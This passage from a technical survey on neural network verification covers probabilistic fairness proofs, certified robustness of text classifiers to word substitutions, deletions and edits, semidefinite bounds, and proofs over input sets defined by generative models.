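This condition requires a zero mean and keeps the probability of large errors within a Gaussian bound with standard deviation σ. On a small MNIST network, the baseline gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. Linear multipliers raised it to 5.6% and linear-exponential multipliers to 23.2%, which is still well below chance.

This gain probably comes from the method's assumption that errors in different pixels are independent. If all 784 pixel errors in an MNIST image had the same sign, their sum could reach 31. With independent errors, the standard deviation of the sum is at most 1.12. Of the two multipliers, only the exponential one can use this cancellation. Setting σ to 0.1 excludes only noise with a nonzero mean, because by Hoeffding's lemma, any zero-mean noise between −0.04 and 0.04 satisfies the condition even with σ = 0.04. Using σ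 = 0.04 would therefore have been equally valid and might have given a stronger guarantee.

Electronic noise plausibly affects each pixel independently, but a change in lighting shifts many pixels together. Berrada and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is.

### Fairness across a population

If the distribution of the inputs is known and the network is deterministic, a verifier can bound probabilities by dividing up the input space. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, apply this to fairness. The fairness property in the first section requires two applicants who differ only in gender to get the same decision. A network satisfies it automatically if it never receives the applicant's gender, even if it disadvantages women through other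 inputs. Boetius and colleagues instead verify demographic parity, which compares whole groups:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ 0.8.

The algorithm bounds the network's output on a box of inputs. If the answer is "yes" throughout the box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on P(yes). If the answer is "no" throughout, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It then splits the remaining boxes, starting with the most probable ones, and repeats. Suppose it has narrowed the approval rate to between 42% and 46% for the disadvantaged group and between 48% and 51% for the advantaged one. The ratio is then at least 0.42/0.51 = 0.82, which proves the property even though neither rate is known exactly.

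These bounds hold with certainty, and Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually settles every case except borderline ones, such as a ratio of exactly 0.8. On an older fairness benchmark, the algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the earlier tool FairSquare. It can also bound how often a network is unsafe. For one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, it proved within an hour that between 1.12% and 1.75% of inputs violate a safety property. An exact method took almost nine hours to find the true figure, 1.43%.

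The number of inputs is the main obstacle. Boetius and colleagues used census data to test a network of ten neurons that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. With seven inputs, such as age, education and working hours, the proof took less than 30 minutes on a desktop computer, but with eight it did not finish within an hour.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits more carefully. They sample inputs near the border between safe and unsafe outputs and fit a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, whose branches become the new boxes. For one ACAS Xu network with Gaussian noise on its five inputs, they proved in 47 seconds that the output is safe with probability at least 98.5%. Basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours. However, the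 version they tested always split the longest side of a box, which Boetius and colleagues had found to work less well in practice than their preferred rule. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap between the proven bounds ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that high-dimensional inputs remain a problem.

Images have too many pixels for this approach. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split on whether a hidden neuron's input is positive or negative, as many ordinary verifiers do. They check whether a classifier has at least a 95% chance of keeping its label when Gaussian noise affects the image. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method settled every case within two minutes, while the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues settled 23%. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, Wang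 and Tsiotras's method settled 48% of cases and the other algorithm settled 92%.

Splitting on neurons produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities are hard to compute exactly, as Boetius and colleagues had noted. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate these probabilities by sampling. Their results have a statistical confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases, but they are not proven.

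All three methods take the input distribution as given. For the census data, Boetius and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the population, so the fairness proof applies to the people that model describes. If the bank's real applicants differ from them, the approval ratio may fall below 0.8 without contradicting the proof. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) address uncertainty about the input distribution in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*. They use probability boxes, which set lower and upper limits on the chance that an input falls below each value. An earlier method based on these boxes gives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks, but the bounds are too conservative. The sampling-based version aims to tighten them.

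## Text: changed words, deleted words and the length of the output

Most of the input sets so far have been boxes, which suit images because changing a pixel slightly gives another image. Text has no such small changes, because a network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and almost every point in a box around an embedding corresponds to no word. Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to meaning. For example, the embeddings of "good" and "bad" are often close together because the words appear in similar contexts. Inserting one word also shifts every later word by one position, so two nearly identical texts can look completely different when compared position by position.

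Researchers therefore usually define the input set by a list of allowed edits. In 2019, a team at DeepMind and a team at Stanford published proofs for such sets at about the same time.

### Substituted words and typos

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) allowed up to δ substitutions anywhere in a text. In some tests a word could become a synonym, and in others a letter could become a neighboring letter on the keyboard. The set of altered texts is finite, so a computer can in principle check all of them. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, and up to three typos give 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 altered versions. But the largest set in the same data has more than 1.4 million.

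To avoid checking each version, Huang and colleagues enclose them all in a convex set. A box would be far too large, because it would include texts in which every word has changed at once. They use a simplex instead:

1. Take every version of the text with exactly one substitution.
2. Move each of these points δ times as far from the original text.
3. Take the smallest convex set that contains the original and all the moved points.

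This set contains every text with up to δ substitutions. For example, when δ = 2, a text with its first and second words changed is the midpoint between two corners of the set. One corner doubles the change to the first word, and the other doubles the change to the second.

Suppose a text has three words, each represented by the number 0, and an attacker may replace up to two of them with words represented by 1. For a neuron that adds the three numbers, the box gives an upper bound of 3, while the simplex gives 2, the true maximum. The simplex also gives 2 for a neuron that depends only on the first word, although the true maximum there is 1.

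Sorting would give a tighter bound in such cases. Each weighted sum in the first layer is linear in the embeddings, so its largest increase is the sum of the δ largest increases from changing single words. This is the same calculation as for an attacker who may change at most k pixels. The simplex bound is δ times the single largest increase, which is always at least as large as the sum of the δ largest.

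After the first layer, Huang and colleagues use ordinary interval bounds, and they also train networks to keep those bounds tight. They tested shallow convolutional networks on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. These are the shares of test examples that the networks classified correctly:

| Test | Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | Exhaustive check |
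|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, 3 typos | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, 3 typos | Verified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | Verified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
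| AG News, 2 typos | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, 2 typos | Verified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The exhaustive check gives the true share of sentences on which a network is robust. The equivalent figure for images is rarely available. With adversarial training on typos in SST, the network appeared robust on 74.9% of sentences under the attack, but the exhaustive check put the figure at 25.8%. Interval bounds were close to the exhaustive result for networks with verified training and very loose for the others.

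*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford (2019), sets no limit on the number of substitutions. An attacker may replace every word at once, each with one of up to eight similar words. A typical film review then has about 10^31 versions, so checking them all is impossible. But a box suits this set much better, because every word can change at the same time. Jia and colleagues draw the smallest box around the embeddings of each word's substitutes. They also train an extra layer that first transforms the embeddings so that each group of substitutes fills its box more closely. Without this layer, they could prove robustness for at most 52.2% of reviews.

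They tested film reviews from IMDB and pairs of sentences from SNLI, where the network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. These results are for a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler network on SNLI that adds up the embeddings:

| Data | Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
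| IMDB | Verified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI | Verified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true shares lie between the last two columns, so the bounds are tight after verified training. Jia and colleagues also derived interval rules for products and for softmax inside a network. These rules let them verify networks with attention, which weighs words by their relevance to each other, and LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. The LSTM did worse, with proofs for 63.0% of reviews, probably because the bounds get looser over a long text.

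Jia and colleagues considered a seemingly simpler way to guarantee robustness, which is to give all similar words the same embedding. But this would also give words with opposite meanings the same embedding. If "good" resembles "decent" and "decent" resembles "mediocre", all three need the same embedding. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

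Both kinds of proof depend on the list of substitutions. Huang and colleagues allowed a synonym change that turns "fails loudly" into "fails aloud", which few readers would consider equivalent. Neither input set contains text with an added or missing word.

### Confidence after deleting words

A robust network keeps its prediction when the input changes in ways that should not matter, but a network can also fail by keeping its prediction after the evidence for it has been removed. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, give an example from SNLI. Their network was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" implies "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting some words from the first sentence raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples, they could delete at least 78% of the first sentence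 without lowering the network's confidence.

Their specification rules out such increases. If ŷ is the label the network predicts for the full text x, then

P(ŷ|x′) ≤ P(ŷ|x)

for every x′ that results from deleting words in the first sentence. Like the monotonicity check at a single applicant, this compares every other input with one fixed input. It doesn't require confidence to keep falling as more words disappear. There are also reasonable exceptions. Deleting "probably" from "A boy is probably holding a toy" should make a network more confident that he is holding one. Welbl and colleagues accept this because such words are very rare in their data.

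A sentence of n words has about 2^n possible deletions, but the network's use of attention makes it possible to bound all of them together. For each word of the second sentence, the network computes weights for the words of the first sentence and uses them to average those words' embeddings. The weights always add up to 1, so deleting words increases the remaining weights. The result is still an average of embeddings from the first sentence, so each of its coordinates stays between that coordinate's smallest and largest values among those embeddings, whichever words are deleted.

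The network also adds together lists of positive numbers, one list for each word of the first sentence. Deleting words can only lower the resulting sums. For example, if three words contribute 1, 2 and 4 to a sum, the total is 7, and deleting one or two of the words leaves between 1 and 6. The verifier then passes these intervals through the remaining layers to get an upper limit on the confidence, which it compares with the confidence for the full text.

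This took 3 seconds for 300 examples. An exhaustive search took almost 13 hours, even though it gave up on an example after 200,000 deletions. Welbl and colleagues tested SNLI and MNLI, a similar dataset with longer sentences. The last two columns count only examples with a correct prediction:

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Proved | Search finds no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
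| SNLI | Adversarial | 76.1% | 5.5% | 23.8% |
| SNLI | Verified | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 60.0% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| MNLI | Adversarial | 58.7% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| MNLI | Verified | 45.0% | 17.4% | 19.1% |

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the search finds violations of the property on almost every example. Verified training helps, but it reduces accuracy on MNLI to 45%, not far above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

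Ranking networks by verified share can also put them in the wrong order. For SNLI sentences of up to 12 words, Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion. After adversarial training, the property held for 31.9% of these examples, but the verifier proved it for only 5.1%. After verified training, it held for 20.7%, and the verifier proved it for 19.3%. Verified training had done much better in an exhaustive check of typos, so neither training method is reliably better across properties.

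The specification also fails to catch the most extreme form of the problem, a network that ignores the first sentence completely. Such a network always passes because deleting words from that sentence does not change its output. Welbl and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that read only the second sentence, and these networks do much better than chance on SNLI. Reporting accuracy alongside the verified share is therefore not enough. One would also need to check that the prediction changes when the first sentence does.

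### The length of the output

A translation system produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, feeding each one back in as input, until it produces a special end marker. If it doesn't produce the marker, it can go on for a very long time, which wastes computation and may break a program designed for short answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Bunel and colleagues, 2019) therefore studies the requirement that a network stop within K steps for every input in a given set.

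They assume that the network always picks the token with the highest score. At each step t, let mₜ be the highest score of any other token minus the score of the end marker. The output continues past step K only if mₜ is positive at every step up to K, so the violation is

F(x) = min(m₁, m₂, …, m_K).

For example, if the margins are 3, 1 and −0.5, the network stops at the third step. The requirement holds if F is negative for every allowed input.

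To prove this, Wang and colleagues write out K copies of the step as one mixed-integer program, like the one used for monotone networks. Their program has a binary variable for each ReLU and, at every step, one for each token the network might choose. Given enough time, the solver finds either a proof or a counterexample.

They applied this only to a small network that lists the one to three handwritten digits in an image. The network's list for an altered image had to be no longer than the correct list. With 30 minutes per image, the solver could prove this for small perturbation radii, but it often ran out of time at larger ones. With pixel values ranging from −1 to 1, an attack at a radius of 0.1 made the network read "6, 1" as "6, 1, 1".

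The paper gives no proofs for its larger networks. For a German-to-English translation system, Wang and colleagues searched for inputs that produce long outputs. When they could replace every word, 10% of attacks produced more than 100 tokens, and one input of 3 tokens produced 575. The long outputs typically repeated the same word. For Show-and-Tell, a network that writes captions for photographs, they attacked 500 images and found only one caption longer than 20 words, the maximum in its training data. This suggests that its captions are hard to lengthen, but it doesn't prove a limit. Welbl and colleagues later described the paper as proving limits for translation systems too, but it doesn't.

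A developer can guarantee a maximum length much more easily by stopping the program after K tokens than by proving it, but stopping the program can cut off an answer in the middle. A proof shows that the network always finishes by itself within the limit.

### Inserted words and larger models

More recent certificates cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. They use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

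*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proves robustness to inserting, deleting or replacing individual characters. Its method, LipsLev, computes an upper bound on how much one edit can change the difference between two logits, much as Leino and Fredrikson did for changes to an image. LipsLev computes a bound for each layer and multiplies these bounds, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

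The networks are tiny, with a single convolutional layer, and the limit makes them much less accurate. On film-review sentences, accuracy fell from 87.2% with ordinary training to 66.6%. On AG News, LipsLev proved robustness to one edit for 38.8% of articles, while checking every possible edit showed that 62.1% were robust. The exhaustive check took about 29 seconds per article, so it may well be the better choice for a single edit when speed doesn't matter. It was too slow for two edits. There, LipsLev proved robustness for 13.9% of articles, and an attack failed on 46.5%.

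*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, describes LipsLev in its section on language models, but the method does not cover transformers, the networks that modern language models use. A transformer has no overall limit on how fast its output can change. Most transformers also take tokens, which are groups of characters, as input, so one typo can change several tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier verifiers for transformers, but these handle only synonym substitutions.

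Randomized smoothing does work on transformers. For text, the noise consists of deleting most of the words in each copy at random.

Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion, and 80% of the copies get the label "spam". If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement survives in only 10% of copies and the other copies are unchanged, so the share labeled "spam" is still at least 70%. With three replacements, at least one survives in 27.1% of copies, so the share is at least 52.9% and the label can't change. With four, the lower bound falls below 50% and the guarantee fails. Insertions work in a similar way, because deleting an inserted word restores the original text.

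*CERT-ED* (2024) uses the same deletion rate for every text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, which can usually lose more without becoming unrecognizable. The team tested it on RoBERTa-base, a transformer with about 125 million parameters, using reviews, emails and news articles. The number of edits covered by the guarantee rose by more than 50% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

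They also report that the median number of texts covered by a guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase corresponds to only about five more edits. Such a text has 10 million possible single-word substitutions, and each further edit multiplies the total by a similar amount.

As with images, these guarantees are statistical and cover only the smoothed classifier, not RoBERTa's answer on the full text. The method runs the network on 4,000 shortened copies of each text, and each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing such certificates, including the one in *CERT-ED*, with substitutes that take less computation. The substitutes' guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.

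*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models used as classifiers. Its certificate gives the number of words an attacker can replace without changing the label. This is still robustness of a single label, and it doesn't cover the text the model writes when it answers a question.

Written answers are much harder to verify because each token the model chooses affects all the later ones. In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could prove anything useful about translation. The exact method of Wang and colleagues needs a binary variable for every possible token at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 500-token answer, it would need 50 million variables before counting any neurons, far more than the exact solver for monotone networks could handle.

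It is also hard to find properties worth proving. A limit on length or a ban on certain words is easy to write as a formula, but a program can enforce these directly as the model generates text. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is true or harmful.

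## Input sets learned from data: variation described by a generative model

A car's vision system should recognize a truck at noon, at dusk and in fog. These changes greatly alter nearly every pixel. A small box around a photograph therefore excludes the changed images, and a box big enough to include them also contains pictures of other things. Nobody has a formula for what dusk does to a photograph, or for how a face looks as it turns or its skin tone varies.

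A generative model can replace the formula. This model is a network G that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector z, into an image. If the light fades as z changes, the images G(z) for all z in a small box form an input set with varying light. Attaching the classifier f to the generator's output gives a single network, f(G(z)), whose input set is an ordinary box of latent vectors.

The verifier must also bound the generator's outputs, which is difficult because developers train generators to produce convincing images, not to give tight bounds. Verified training of the classifier doesn't make the generator easier to bound. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, built a verifier for networks trained without verification in mind.

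### A semidefinite verifier that fits in memory

Their method describes a ReLU with input v and output a by three conditions:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ v
- a(a − v) ≤ 0

Given the first two conditions, neither factor in the third can be negative, so the product is at most zero only if a = 0 or a = v, and the description is exact. The bounds l and u on a neuron are also written as a quadratic condition, (v − l)(v − u) ≤ 0. Dathathri and colleagues then add all the conditions to the objective with multipliers, as in the 2018 dual. The multipliers can't be negative because the conditions are inequalities. The maximum of the resulting quadratic function of all the neurons is an upper bound on the worst violation.

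Take the larger of two numbers in [0, 1], for which intervals gave a bound of 2 and the triangle relaxation 1.5. If m is the output, the conditions include (m − x₁)(m − x₂) ≤ 0, and x² ≤ x for each input. With multipliers of 1.4 and 0.7, the function is

m − 1.4(m − x₁)(m − x₂) + 0.7(x₁ − x₁²) + 0.7(x₂ − x₂²).

Its maximum is about 1.21, much closer to the true value of 1.

Maximizing a quadratic function over a box is hard in general, so the method bounds the maximum with an eigenvalue. Scale every neuron to lie between −1 and 1, and let v now be the list containing the constant 1 and all N neuron values. The function then has the form c + ½vᵀMv, where the multipliers determine the number c and the symmetric matrix M. The value of vᵀMv is at most the largest eigenvalue of M times the squared length of v, which is at most N + 1. The worst violation is therefore at most

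c + ½(N + 1)·max(0, largest eigenvalue of M).

Adding a multiplier for each entry of v tightens the bound further. Dathathri and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the same bound as an earlier semidefinite program for robustness.

A standard solver for that program needs memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons. The new method finds the eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which multiplies M by one vector after another without ever storing M itself. Each product takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network, and memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons.

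Lanczos approximates eigenvalues, and an estimate that is too low would make the bound wrong. Poor multipliers, like the outputs of a badly trained learned verifier, just loosen the bound. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use Lanczos only while searching for multipliers, where each step takes 0.2 seconds on a large network, and switch to an exact method for the final bound, which takes 5 minutes.

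They tested robustness on 500 images per network. The last three columns show the share of images that the network classifies correctly under attack, and the shares for which each relaxation gives a proof:

| Network | Radius | Under attack | Semidefinite | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
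| MNIST, trained for linear proofs | 0.1 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

Linear relaxations are almost as good as semidefinite bounds on the one network trained for them, but nearly useless on the rest. The semidefinite bounds also loosen as networks get larger. The larger CIFAR-10 network, with about 2 million parameters instead of 200,000, withstands more attacks, but its robustness can be proved on fewer images. Verifying a single image could take three hours on a graphics card.

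For a CIFAR-10 classifier that engineers can retrain, verified training gives far more proofs at this radius. The semidefinite method is more useful for networks that someone else trained for another purpose, such as generators. Its successor *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines the tightness of semidefinite bounds with the speed of bound propagation, on networks with up to 65,000 neurons. It covers only input changes within a Euclidean ball, but a ball is a natural shape for a set of latent vectors.

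### Stability of a decoder

Dathathri and colleagues also verified part of a generative model. A variational autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image s into a normal distribution over latent vectors, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate. The decoder D turns a latent vector back into an image. The specification requires the decoded image to stay close to the original when the latent vector moves away from the mean:

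‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ τ whenever |zᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ ασᵢ for every i.

The left side sums the squared differences over all pixels, so the property is quadratic, like the pendulum's energy law. The value of τ is 40.97, the median squared distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit with a different label.

The experiment used a convolutional decoder with about 10,000 neurons and tested 100 digits. Up to α = 0.1, the share of digits for which the semidefinite bounds proved the property closely matched the share for which an attack found no violation. Interval bounds proved the property for half of the digits only up to about α = 0.01, while the semidefinite bounds did so up to about 0.5. Interval bounds are weak here partly because they bound each pixel separately.

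This is good evidence that the relaxation is tight for a second kind of quadratic property, but the property is weak. Because τ is a median, half of the digits have a neighbor with a different label within the tolerance, and the decoder could output that neighbor and still pass. The boxes are also small compared with the encoder's distribution. A normal variable lies within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time, so with ten latent variables, for example, the box at α = 0.5 would contain only about 0.007% of the distribution. The experiment also doesn't involve a classifier, so it doesn't show that one would recognize the decoded digits.

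### Following a line through the latent space

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) attached a classifier to the decoder of a generative model. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decoded the points on the straight line between the two latent vectors. The decoded images show the head turning from one side to the other. The classifier detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young", and the specification requires its predictions to stay the same throughout the turn.

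A convex relaxation of this set must include images that the generator never produces. Any convex set that contains the two end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which is a blur of two half-transparent faces, and a proof would have to hold for that blur too. In a smaller test on MNIST, two precise convex methods could not prove anything.

Mirman and colleagues avoid the problem by following the line itself. A ReLU network bends a straight line into a chain of straight pieces, with a new corner wherever a neuron switches on or off. Tracking every piece is exact but can exhaust a graphics card's memory. Their method, ApproxLine, replaces runs of short neighboring pieces with boxes and keeps the longer pieces exact. It handled a decoder and a detector with nearly 100,000 neurons in total, about ten times as many as Dathathri and colleagues' decoder.

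For one face, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn. They also proved that 30 attributes stay the same as the latent vector moves in a direction that adds a mustache. The method also bounds the share of a line on which an answer is right. For the attribute "no beard", that share was between 83.522% and 83.528%. However, the proof can't show whether a detector is making a mistake when it stops reporting "no beard" as a mustache grows.

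A line is also a very thin input set. The proof covers only one path from left to right, so a slightly different path, with the light a little lower, needs another proof.

### Learning the set from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn sets with many dimensions. They collect pairs of images, such as the same room under two different lamps, and train a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes the original image and a latent vector and produces the altered image. The input set for an image x is then

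S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in each scene. When an attack chose the lighting from the largest learned set, accuracy was 27.1% for networks trained on the photographs and 35.4% for networks trained on attacks from the set. These figures come from attacks and are not guarantees, which Wong and Kolter obtain by applying randomized smoothing to the latent vector.

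*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) replaces the smoothing with a proof that holds with certainty. Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, which keep pixel values in range but which many verifiers handle badly. Wu and colleagues first bound each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a counterexample, they check it on the real network. If it is not a counterexample there, they add tighter bounds just around that point and try again.

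They tried this on 100 correctly classified images for each type of change, with 20 minutes per image. The radius δ is in standard deviations of the generator's latent distribution:

| Change | Proved, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

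The proofs showed differences that sampling did not. Two training methods gave almost the same accuracy on generated images of sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% of images with one method and 73.8% with the other. Some of that difference may arise because one network is easier to verify.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) moves from proofs about single images to proofs about a vehicle, an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. The paper's generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading and two latent variables, and produces the camera image. Attaching the controller to the generator gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

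The aircraft's possible positions and headings were divided into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands over all the images the generator can produce there, which determine the cells the aircraft might reach next. Repeating this proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway and pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. Unlike most proofs in this field, this one covers a whole region of states and unlimited time.

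Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem drastically. The original images were 200 by 360 pixels in color, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Katz and colleagues reduced them to 8 by 16 in gray and trained a smaller network to imitate their original generator. Verifiers have since become faster. The 2025 competition included a benchmark named after conditional generators of this type, and Kaulen and colleagues report that several tools settled most of its cases in under a minute.

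Another design avoids verifying the generator. In *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021), the classifier and the generator share an encoder, so the verifier only has to propagate a box of latent vectors through the last part of the classifier, which plain interval bounds can handle. But the classifier in use starts from an image, so the proof may not apply to a generated image if encoding it doesn't return the latent vector that produced it.

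### What the generator leaves out

A proof over a learned set covers only the images that the generator can produce, which is the main objection to all this work. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 images from a 200-meter stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. Their proof therefore does not extend to another runway, or to weather and times of day missing from those images.

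Wu and colleagues accept the objection but argue that a gap between a formal specification and reality is common to all formal verification. They add that a successful proof still covers a large class of realistic changes, and that when a proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

Looking at counterexamples is useful for finding images that the generator should not produce, but it cannot reveal real images that the generator misses, because every counterexample comes from the generator. A generator with little variety also makes proofs easier, so a high verified share may be a sign of poor coverage.

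Coverage therefore has to be measured separately. Katz and colleagues do this by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. One of their candidate generators produced only views between the dashes of the centerline. Many training images had no close match among its outputs, so they chose a different generator. After noticing odd images near the edges of the latent space, they also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the space. They report that this barely changed the distances from the training images to their closest matches. Because the measurement uses the generator's training images, it does not show how well the generator covers new ones.

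Wong and Kolter make a similar measurement on test images. The average error between a real altered image and its closest match in the learned set was 0.005 for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.006 for lighting changes. If this is a mean squared error on pixels from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255. Changes of 8 steps are enough to fool most classifiers, so a proof for the closest match guarantees little about the real image.

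Wu and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder of this kind has a small error, but they acknowledge that the conditions for this result may not hold in practice.

The size of the latent set matters too, because a proof covers only the variation inside it. Wong and Kolter's three radii for CIFAR-10 take in 25%, 50% and 75% of the latent vectors of real corrupted images. Wu and colleagues' sets cover much less of what their generator can produce. At δ = 0.5 a set contains at most 38% of the generator's latent distribution, and at δ = 0.1 at most 8%, even with only one latent variable. Their 76 proofs for sheared digits apply only within these sets.

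A box of pixel changes around each generated image could close the gap to the real images if it were large enough to include them. Katz and colleagues suggest combining pixel changes with the generative model's variation in future work. With errors like those in Wong and Kolter's work, the box would need a radius of at least 18 steps, and verification is already difficult with current methods at 8.

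A physical model of the camera may be more reliable where one exists. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts with a three-dimensional scene made of many small colored blobs and computes bounds on every image a camera could record while moving within a given range. An engineer can state that range in meters and degrees, which is far easier to check than a range of latent vectors. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the blobs represent the scene.

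### Specifications taken from trained networks

Some researchers derive input sets from the classifier itself. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that boxes around training images almost never contain new images. The largest box radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel.

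An input set can also be defined by an activation pattern. In a digit classifier, the pattern for each digit lists the neurons that are on in at least 99% of that digit's training images and those that are off in at least 99%. The input set contains every image that produces this pattern, however far it is from the training data. Fixing a neuron as on or off also removes one of the choices that make exact verification slow.

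For the digit 1, Marabou proved that every image with the pattern gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and no test image of another digit. No proof over small boxes covers nearly as many. The coverage depends heavily on the 99% level. Fixing only the neurons that agree in all training images gives a looser pattern, which covers 1,124 of the test images of a 1 but also 8 images of other digits. Lowering the level to 90% fixes more neurons, and the pattern then covers only 126. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) searches for the smallest pattern that still allows a proof, because fixing fewer neurons covers more images.

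This approach is circular. The pattern describes how the network behaves when it is given a 1, and the proof shows that the network outputs "1" when it behaves that way. An image with the pattern may not look like a 1 to a person. If the network has learned to rely on something irrelevant, the pattern will include it.

A vision-language model can supply a specification for a separate classifier. The widely used model CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so that an image lies close to a caption that describes it. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes using CLIP to state requirements in terms of concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes the method, which averages CLIP's representations of several captions about wheels to get a vector t for "wheels". A linear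 map then converts the classifier's internal representation r of an image into a vector Wr + d in CLIP's space.

A requirement that pictures labeled "truck" show wheels more strongly than fur could then be written as

(t_wheels − t_fur)·(Wr + d) ≥ 0.

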